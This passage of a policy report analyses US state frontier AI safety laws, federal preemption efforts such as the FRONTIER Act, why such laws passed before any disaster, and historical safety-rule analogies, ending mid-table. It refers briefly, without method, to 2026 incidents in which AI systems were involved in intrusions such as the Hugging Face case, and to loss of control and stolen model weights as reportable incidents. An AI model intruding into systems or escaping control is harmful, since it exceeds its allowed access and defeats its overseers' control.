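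The White House took a voluntary approach. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a meeting at which AI executives endorsed a federal policy that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This agreement goes further on audits than California's law but, unlike that law, is not legally binding.

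The response suggests that a near miss can make officials reconsider measures they had rejected, even if those measures don't quickly become law. In the same session, California required independent child safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots but left frontier audits voluntary. Legislators can picture harm to individual children more easily than a catastrophe that did not happen, which may help explain the difference.

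Timing is another explanation. California's legislature had less than six weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the end of its session on 31 August, which left little time to write and negotiate a new frontier bill. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that urgent legislation, which can take effect sooner, needs a two-thirds vote. The 2027 session will be a fairer test of whether the incidents lead to binding rules.

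Legislators will also need to know about near misses to respond to them. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode. The Carnegie guide predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and serious as models improve. SB 53 apparently did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known AI incident of 2026, so California's first annual summary of incident reports may leave it out.

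## Federal attempts to override the state laws

A safety rule adopted before a disaster is easier to undo than one adopted afterwards, because its supporters have no victims to point to. Its costs are visible from the start, because companies have to write documents and pay auditors, but if no disaster happens, it is hard to tell whether the rule prevented one.

State laws are also vulnerable to federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress can override a state's rule without the state legislature's agreement and without replacing it with an equally strong one. California's working group had pointed out that weak federal rules on tobacco overrode stronger state efforts.

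Congress considered overriding state AI laws before any state had a frontier law. In July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have broadly barred states from enforcing laws that restricted AI models, and its supporters had tried shortening it to five years. If it had become law, the three frontier laws would probably have been unenforceable. The main proposals of 2026 offered federal safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws.

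### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. His executive order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives several officials work to do:

- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
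- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts state rules.

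The order can't repeal a state law. A developer has to keep obeying SB 53 until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it, so the task force has to win in court. The order suggests arguing that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The argument about federal regulations looks weak against the frontier laws, because no federal statute imposes similar safety duties on developers. The interstate commerce argument looks stronger, because a framework written for California in practice governs a company's conduct everywhere.

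Free speech may be the more difficult issue. The order names only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 relies on compulsory disclosure, so its opponents may have a First Amendment argument that would be harder to use against a ban on risky releases.

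The grant conditions could work without a court ruling against any state law. Agencies may ask a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The law would then remain in statute but have no effect, much like the Delaney Clause. The FCC route is more doubtful because an agency can override state law only with authority from Congress. The order cites no statute that gives the FCC authority over AI models.

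On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that included preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws among its seven priorities, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The December order had required the administration's proposal to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but had no such requirement for frontier safety laws.

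### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials who had previously dismissed such risks. According to *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock's 2026 analysis for LawAI, the government used export controls on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Officials had no law designed for this purpose, and Anthropic had no set procedure for contesting the decision.

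Eight days earlier, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft bill that would have provided some of the missing law. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan said the dangers of Mythos persuaded her.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold, the published frameworks and the $500 million revenue test for large developers. It goes further on audits and would require each large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license these organisations.

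An Illinois auditor mainly checks a company's conduct against the company's own framework. The federal verifier would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The draft's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model had expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and the model would pass on a simple reading of the test. Many people would not accept that gamble, but the test would at least let an outsider find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company had kept every promise.

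The draft allows fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier or refusing it access, but Bullock noted that a developer could hire a verifier, give it access and still ignore its advice. He hoped a later version would correct this.

The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is also wider than California's. A loss of control or a theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The reporting deadline would be 15 days, as in California.

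In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after a model is released, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal act. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

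The bill has a serious timing flaw. Its override would begin as soon as it became law, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire verifiers, and CAISI would have six months to create a channel for incident reports. For up to a year, a company could be free of its state framework duty without yet having a federal one. The federal duties and the override would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which leaves time for about four rounds of audits. States could then enforce their old laws again if they had not repealed them.

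The override might also affect laws well beyond frontier safety. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a child safety rule for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar doubt, since many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

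### The FRONTIER Act

The June text was a discussion draft released for comment. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader plan. The bill covers only frontier models and changes who has which duties.

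The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, measured over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The Act would cover a start-up that had spent billions but sold little, while the state laws excuse such a company from writing a framework.

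| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Large developers, by revenue and spending |
| Audit against the company's own framework | Yearly, in Illinois only, from 2028 | Every six months | Yearly |
| Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Every six months | Continuing, for very large developers only |
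| Loss of control reportable without injury | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no state statute does. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them as algorithms improve.

The bill's most important addition is a power to stop a model, which ARI had found missing from SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and for 90 days at a time after a written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have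 to justify the order, and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised federal measures like the one against Fable 5, though they would also face a stronger regulator.

The override is narrower than in the June draft. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Despite the word "new", the summary lists three existing laws as targets: SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. The summary gives no end date for the override. If the override were permanent, states would give up more than under the June draft, though over a smaller area.

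The changes won over some sceptics, including Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing. Purser had been worried by the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Despite such support, the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, having also been referred to the science committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The administration's main step that month, the White House Accord, was voluntary and left the state laws in force.

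### State clauses that accept a federal standard

The three states included clauses in their statutes to prepare for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirement or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. The state treats the developer as complying as long as it follows that standard, and violating the standard also violates state law.

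California and New York accept federal substitutes only for incident reports. Illinois also accepts them for frameworks and audits. If Congress adopted the June draft's reporting rule without the override, California could probably accept it, because the draft's deadline is the same as California's and most of its definitions are wider. New York could reasonably refuse, because the draft's 15-day deadline is much longer than its own 72 hours. In Illinois, a company might be able to use one federal audit for both governments, since the federal verifier would check everything an Illinois auditor checks and more.

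These clauses partly address the complaint about duplicated paperwork while letting each state decide what counts as equivalent. They may also protect the laws in court. Judges sometimes find that Congress has implicitly overridden a state law because it conflicts with federal law, and a state law that already gives way to an equivalent federal standard conflicts less. But the clauses do not protect the laws from a statute that expressly forbids state rules, as both Obernolte-Trahan texts do.

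### One national rule or a state floor

Supporters of a single national rule usually begin by objecting to a patchwork of state laws. The executive order warns that 50 different regimes would burden start-ups most, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise of "clear rules of the road". This worry is fair for AI law in general, but it applies poorly to the frontier laws, which are close copies of one another and place few duties on companies with little revenue.

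Bullock's argument about competence is better. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to manage it. An agency can't acquire the necessary experts and experience in a few months, so Congress should start building that capacity now. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Illinois, by comparison, gave no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits, and Bullock expects auditors paid by the companies they examine to compete by going easy on them. California can't realistically make xAI replace its brief, general framework with a more informative one.

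His argument depends on the Commerce Department using its powers well, and he notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The argument also supports a federal law more than an override, since Congress could create the verifiers and the emergency power while letting states keep stricter rules. The reason to include an override is mostly political, because Obernolte accepted audits in exchange for preemption, and a bill without it might lose the Republican votes it needs.

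Critics of the June draft say it gives up too much by overriding state laws. Brad Carson, president of ARI, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor under state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". The states' record partly supports this objection. Every binding frontier safety law in the United States has come from a state, and Illinois could add audits in 2026 only because nothing stopped it from going beyond California. A three-year override enacted in 2026 would have barred similar additions until 2029, while the models kept improving. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he still judged that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good, because Congress might leave it in place long after it had become inadequate.

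He would accept Congress overriding the state rules on catastrophic risk if it left other state rules alone and the federal replacements were stronger. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that. States would lose their freedom to experiment in return for minimum standards, verifiers who can judge safety, and an emergency power to halt a model. This would be a bad exchange if the Commerce Department wrote weak standards or never used the emergency power, because the states could no longer make up for it.

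## Why these laws could pass before a disaster

Two failures, the veto of SB 1047 and the lack of a British law, help test the six enabling conditions. A condition present in both the failures and the successes may have been necessary, but it can't by itself explain why some laws passed and others didn't. The evidence is limited in places because there are few cases and politicians tend to describe their own motives flatteringly.

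### Warnings from inside the industry

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also signed.

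The warnings had their most visible effect in Britain, where they helped to produce a summit and a testing institute, but no law. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, report that the three chief executives met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that same month and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. Shortly before it opened, he said the country should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", but also that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

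The timing suggests that the warnings may have influenced the EU's law. Parliament voted for duties on foundation models two weeks after the May statement, and that autumn negotiators moved towards a separate tier for the most powerful models. But the Council had already been debating general-purpose AI since 2021, before the warnings.

The May statement also predates SB 1047, so it can't explain why Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53. By 2025 he had a detailed report from experts he had chosen himself. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom insisted that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later, in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he credited the working group's report with giving the state a roadmap to regulate "prudently and proactively". He clearly used the report to justify the law, but it is less clear that the report changed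 his mind, because SB 53 left out most of the outside checking that the group had recommended.

### Experiments in place of a near miss

No near miss preceded the EU's duties, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so supporters relied on experiments. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another experiment, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. Both experiments took place before the veto of SB 1047, so they also don't explain why SB 53 became law when SB 1047 did not.

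Sponsors also argued that the danger already existed. In 2024 Wiener told KQED that SB 1047 dealt with "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today". Daniel Didech made a similar argument for his Illinois bill in 2026, and the bill became law.

Dougherty reports that at the signing of the Illinois act, Didech alluded to a more vivid example, Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release to the public. Mythos may have widened support for the act, but Illinois was copying laws that California and New York had adopted without that example. The Hugging Face intrusion became public too late to have influenced any of these laws. Laws of this kind therefore did not need a near miss to pass, and no near miss has yet been enough to produce a stronger one.

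### Few companies, but powerful ones

These governments could all name the companies they wanted to regulate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Britain's government was the only one that produced no bill.

The small number of companies may even have made a British law harder to pass. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation", and called for humility towards them. Most of the companies were foreign and could invest elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have delayed its bill for fear of losing investment, particularly from the United States.

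In California, covering only a small number of companies helped legislators limit opposition. Raising SB 53's revenue threshold made it harder to argue that the law would crush start-ups, a common complaint about SB 1047. But SB 1047 did not become law even though it also covered only very expensive models, so a narrow scope was not enough on its own.

### Laws to copy

An existing text mattered most in New York, where Governor Hochul had a stricter bill rewritten on the model of California's SB 53. The rewrite made the bill weaker but easier to sign. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her description of the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Without SB 53, she would have had to accept the stricter bill, veto it or negotiate a new one from scratch.

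The EU had a different advantage in that its AI Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, so Parliament could add duties to a bill that was going to pass in some form. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the Commission would have needed to propose an amendment and start the legislative process again.

Britain had a testing institute and an EU law it could borrow from. But its governments had presented light regulation as a benefit of leaving the EU, so they had little use for an EU law as a model. In 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that Britain was now "free to establish a regulatory approach" that would make it an AI superpower.

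### Low cost and earlier promises

Companies had promised some of what the laws later required. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others promised to develop and apply safety frameworks that would keep risks at a tolerable level. Senator Scott Wiener said in July 2025 that SB 53 would write such commitments into law.

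That fairly describes the core of SB 53, at least for the leading companies, but less accurately for the Seoul signatories that had still not published a framework. The act also added things a voluntary promise can't supply, such as penalties, legal protection for whistleblowers and incident reports to a state agency.

The other laws fit the description less well. Illinois requires yearly audits, which were not standard practice, and no company had voluntarily accepted fines or model restrictions from the European Commission. In Britain, the leading developers were already letting AISI test models before release, but the government did not make this a legal requirement.

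Existing practice made a law easier for companies to comply with, but did not guarantee that it would pass. SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk only months after the Seoul promises, and he vetoed it. It differed from SB 53, which he later signed, mainly in what it required beyond those promises.

Anthropic (2025) said it endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill relied on disclosure rather than "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". But it also wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. The legislature had just scaled the bill back on both points, so it evidently made those cuts to benefit other companies and trade groups.

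### A political window

In the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Alex Bores described the RAISE Act as "seizing this narrow window". According to the release, technology lobbyists and investors spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. By 2025, the early period that Wansley considers best for regulation had ended for AI. Legislatures still passed the laws, but lobbying weakened them, as one would expect from his argument.

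The lack of a federal law also gave states room to act. In 2024 that gap had looked more temporary. Newsom's veto message mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, and OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress as reasons to leave frontier safety to the federal government. By September 2025, the Office of the Governor of California complained in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) of "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". Hochul and Pritzker made similar complaints when they signed their laws. The U.S. Senate had also voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws two months before SB 53 passed, which left states free to legislate.

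Britain probably had its best chance to pass a frontier AI law just after the 2024 election. The new government said in its first legislative programme that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not commit to a bill in that session. It soon prioritized economic growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the head of the competition regulator because it considered the regulator's plans to promote growth inadequate.

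The table sets the six enablers against the main cases.

| Enabler | EU | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York | Illinois | Britain (no law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider warnings | Yes: 2023 letters | Yes: Hinton and Bengio backed the bill | Yes: working group added evidence | Yes: sponsors cited expert reports | Yes: Anthropic's warning about Mythos | Yes: company heads met Sunak |
| Near miss or comparable disaster | No: only smaller AI harms | No: experiments only | No: experiments only | No: forecasts only | Partly: Mythos and an attack on a water utility | Late: incidents of summer 2026 |
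| Few firms | Yes: upper tier covers few developers | Yes: only models costing over $100 million | Yes: main duties start at $500 million in revenue | Yes: same threshold | Yes: same threshold | Partly: few, but mostly foreign and mobile |
| Low cost | Partly: real safety duties, flexible methods | No: audits, shutdown and release ban | Yes: mostly disclosure | Yes: rewrite removed release ban | Partly: yearly audits | Unknown: no government bill |
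| Legal model or regulator | Yes: AI Act already under negotiation | Weak: no state law to copy | Yes: SB 1047 and EU Act | Yes: SB 53 | Yes: both earlier state laws | Partly: AISI existed, but ministers avoided the EU model |
| Political window | Yes: ChatGPT arrived during talks | Partly: federal action still seemed possible | Yes: Senate had rejected the moratorium | Partly: no federal law, but strong lobbying | Yes: no federal law, and leading developers in favour | Missed: growth took priority after 2024 |

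The clearest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is SB 53's lower cost. The legal model and the political timing also improved between the two bills, so cost doesn't fully explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not.

### What the polls can explain

Polls on SB 1047 gave very different results. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, found 28 percent of likely voters in favour and 46 percent against. He told respondents in the question that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument for the bill. In the Economic Security Project's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a co-sponsor of the bill cited a poll in which 77 percent of Californians were in favour.

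The most trustworthy figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The institute favours regulation, but it wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI, and the questions included arguments from both sides. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Newsom vetoed it two weeks later. The institute noted that voters cared less about AI than about other issues, which probably made the veto less risky for him.

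Support for regulation was just as broad nationally. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans, and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Early in 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

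Public opinion may help explain why the Illinois bill attracted so many votes from both parties, but it doesn't explain what the laws contain. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of respondents favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release. But neither the EU nor any of the three states requires companies to wait for an outside reviewer's approval. Public opinion gave legislators a reason to pass laws, but companies and governors had much more influence over the text.

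### Reacting to social media

A rival explanation is that lawmakers were reacting to harm from social media. On this view, they had acted too late on it and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. The supporters of SB 53 included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council, which usually focus on children and media. The Assembly's analysis also includes a warning about chatbots that flatter people to keep them engaged.

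Disappointment with social media probably widened the coalition behind SB 53, but it had little effect on the act's content, which deals with mass casualties and very large property damage. Newsom did not mention social media in his signing message, and the Assembly's main historical comparison was with tobacco. In Illinois, Didech compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, technologies he thought governments had made trustworthy.

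This explanation fits Britain less well. Its politicians had worried about social media for years and passed the Online Safety Act, but they did not then regulate frontier models. In the EU, the rules on copyright and training data responded to existing complaints, but those complaints were about AI itself. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk went well beyond the harms people had already seen.

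### Companies choosing the lighter rule

Large companies may also have accepted light rules to avoid heavier or conflicting ones. OpenAI's changing position fits this explanation well. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 its chief of global affairs asked Newsom to treat any developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency, as complying with California's rules (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and already worked with the federal agency, so the proposal would have spared it most new duties. In 2026 it supported the Illinois bill, which closely followed laws that already applied to it or soon would.

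Lobbyists in New York used the same logic. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), they won changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 by arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final law as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Once California had acted, a different law in New York might have cost companies much more than a copy of California's, which cost them little.

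This explanation fits the later state laws better than the first, California's SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. The main trade groups did not accept it even after the September amendments, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that openly supported it before it passed. The explanation also fits the EU poorly, since Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed their governments to resist all binding rules.

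The companies sometimes supported stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill over TechNet's objections, even though its audits went beyond what California and New York required. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion. By then it was already paying for stronger safeguards and needed to repair its reputation.

### Asking for little

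The simplest and best-supported explanation is that the laws passed because they demanded so little. The California Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch". In both California and New York, the legislature passed a bill that banned unreasonably risky releases, but the governor would sign only a version without the ban. South Korea's act also fits this explanation because its fines are tiny.

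The EU's rules are the main exception among the laws that passed, since they let the Commission restrict models and impose large fines. A law with real powers could therefore pass before a disaster, but this one had unusual help from the wider negotiations on the AI Act, and its heaviest duties fell mainly on companies from outside Europe.

Low compliance costs were not enough either, as Britain shows. A British copy of SB 53 would have required OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to do little beyond what they were already doing for California, and ministers could have introduced one at any time after September 2025. They seem to have held back less because of compliance costs than because they feared losing American investment and, by late 2026, early access to American models. A less demanding bill would not necessarily have removed that fear.

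## Whether these laws are strong or weak precedents

An early safety law that requires little may still be worth copying if legislators can strengthen it before a disaster. Four older rules can help us judge how likely that is. One of them, Britain's Red Flag Acts, is the standard example of regulating too harshly too soon, though their history fits that description less well than people usually assume.

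### Four older rules

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some of these experiments, fearing they could create dangerous organisms such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. Researchers everywhere observed the pause, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015). In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, California, worked out precautions for resuming the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that required laboratories to contain the organisms and barred a few kinds of experiment. The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant, while researchers without NIH money followed them voluntarily. The guidelines preceded any known harm and even evidence of danger. *Regulating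 Science* (Fogleman 1987) points out that most of the hazards were still speculative at the time. NIH relaxed the guidelines as it learned more, and by 2015 they restricted very little.

Licensing for civilian nuclear reactors also came early, and it had much more legal force. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own reactors for the first time, but they needed one permission from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, to build a reactor and another to run it. No commercial power reactor was operating in the United States in 1954, so licensing came before the kind of public disaster it was meant to prevent, though not before all harm from radiation. The atomic bombs of 1945 had shown what radiation does to people, and the core of a Canadian research reactor had partly melted in 1952. Because the government had held a monopoly on reactors, the act gave companies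 a new freedom, and they had no existing business to defend against it. By 1988, as Morone and Woodhouse observed, American reactors had run for more than two decades without significantly harming public health.

The Steamboat Act of 1838 was the first federal safety regulation in the United States, but it was a reaction to years of boiler explosions. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that their laws were nearly useless because they covered only travel within each state. The US Senate passed a bill in early 1838, and the House acted only after the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati that April, killing about 150 people. The law, U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, required steamboats to have a licence and a boiler inspection every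 six months. The penalty for running without a licence was $500, and officials could seize the boat. But the act did not define a safe boiler, so the inspector just gave an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid the inspector $5 and had to post the certificate on board for passengers to read.

Britain's Red Flag Acts, which regulated steam engines on ordinary roads, were at least partly a reaction to accidents. A Locomotive Act of 1861 limited engines to ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns, and let the home secretary restrict them where they were dangerous. People had already been hurt. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, describes an engine in London that frightened the horses of an omnibus, which overturned and broke passengers' arms and legs. By 1865 the local restrictions had almost ended a valuable way of hauling loads, according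 to the bill's sponsor in Hansard's *Second Reading*. Engine owners and farmers campaigned for relief, according to Agnew, a historian of these engines. The act of 1865 took away the home secretary's power, but it cut the limits to four miles an hour and two in towns, required someone to walk sixty yards ahead with a red flag, and allowed fines of up to £10. During the debate, the home secretary mentioned fatal accidents (Hansard).

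The rule did its worst damage decades later, when it was applied to a technology its drafters had not imagined. The courts decided that a "locomotive" was any vehicle not moved by a horse or a person's legs. Lord Harris told the House of Lords in 1896 that even a motor tricycle therefore needed three attendants (Hansard). Montgomery, in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*, writes that Parliament had dropped the flag requirement in 1878, though a speaker in the Commons still described it as the law in 1896 (Hansard). Parliament exempted light vehicles that year, about a decade after the first petrol cars appeared in Germany. Many writers have blamed the delay for Britain losing its early lead in motoring, a claim that *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* repeats without trying to prove.

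The Red Flag Acts are therefore better evidence against leaving legal definitions out of date than against legislating early. The law treated a one-ton car like a fourteen-ton traction engine because both moved under their own power. Training compute could become a similarly poor way to decide which developers a law covers. But a developer wrongly covered by SB 53 would have to publish documents, which is a much smaller burden than driving at walking pace.

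### The six tests

The table applies the six tests from the start of the report to the four main laws.

| Test | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it precede the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it forbid or gate conduct? | Partly: providers must reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can restrict a model | No: companies must follow their own frameworks | No: companies must file a statement, but not prove safety | No: a company can release a model before its audit |
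| Does it apply where the danger arises? | Partly: covers risks from development, but lawyers dispute its reach over unreleased models | Partly: frameworks and confidential summaries cover internal use | Partly: as in California | Partly: as in California, with an auditor checking the summaries |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Yes: the AI Office can test models, though its staff is small | Barely: they can compare published documents | Barely: a new office can ask for more reports | Partly: yearly audits from 2028, against the company's own framework |
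| Are the penalties large for the firm? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it survive its first test and political change? | So far: the Omnibus left the duties alone, but the Commission has announced no fine | Doubtful: it apparently did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and Congress may override it | Too early: in force from January 2027 | Too early: in force from January 2027 |

All four laws were made before any catastrophe of the kind they target, as were the recombinant DNA guidelines and reactor licensing. The EU's law is the strongest precedent, mainly because of its inspection powers and fines. Illinois's law comes next because of its audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act score well only on timing, though New York's office could improve the RAISE Act's score on outside checking.

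None of the four laws comes close to reactor licensing in blocking an activity until a regulator approves it. If the AEC doubted that a reactor was safe, it could keep the reactor off by withholding the licence. The European Commission has to act to stop a particular model, and the three states cannot stop one under these laws.

However, a licence requirement alone does not make a rule strong. The Steamboat Act scored better than SB 53 on gating, since a boat could not legally sail without a licence, but it was a poor safety law. Inspectors disagreed about what was safe, and few qualified people had no financial interest in building steamboats. A licence for frontier models might have had the same fault in 2025, because nobody had settled how much risk was acceptable or which tests could measure it. This is a fair argument for starting with disclosure, but a weaker one against banning clearly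 unreasonable releases, as New York's original bill would have done.

The Steamboat Act also resembles the Illinois audit in that the company being examined pays the examiner. Illinois has stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but it lets developers choose their own auditors, whereas a judge appointed the steamboat inspectors.

The recombinant DNA guidelines did best at applying where the danger arose, because they covered experiments inside the laboratory, before anyone had a product to sell. The frontier laws are weaker on this point, particularly for models still being tested, as the incidents of 2026 showed. NIH was also paying for much of the DNA research, an advantage that legislators can't easily copy because frontier developers pay for their own research.

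### What the fines amount to

The next table compares the states' maximum fines, including California's (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025), with the EU's maximum for a developer at the states' revenue threshold and for a much larger one.

| | Revenue of $500 million a year | Revenue of $30 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
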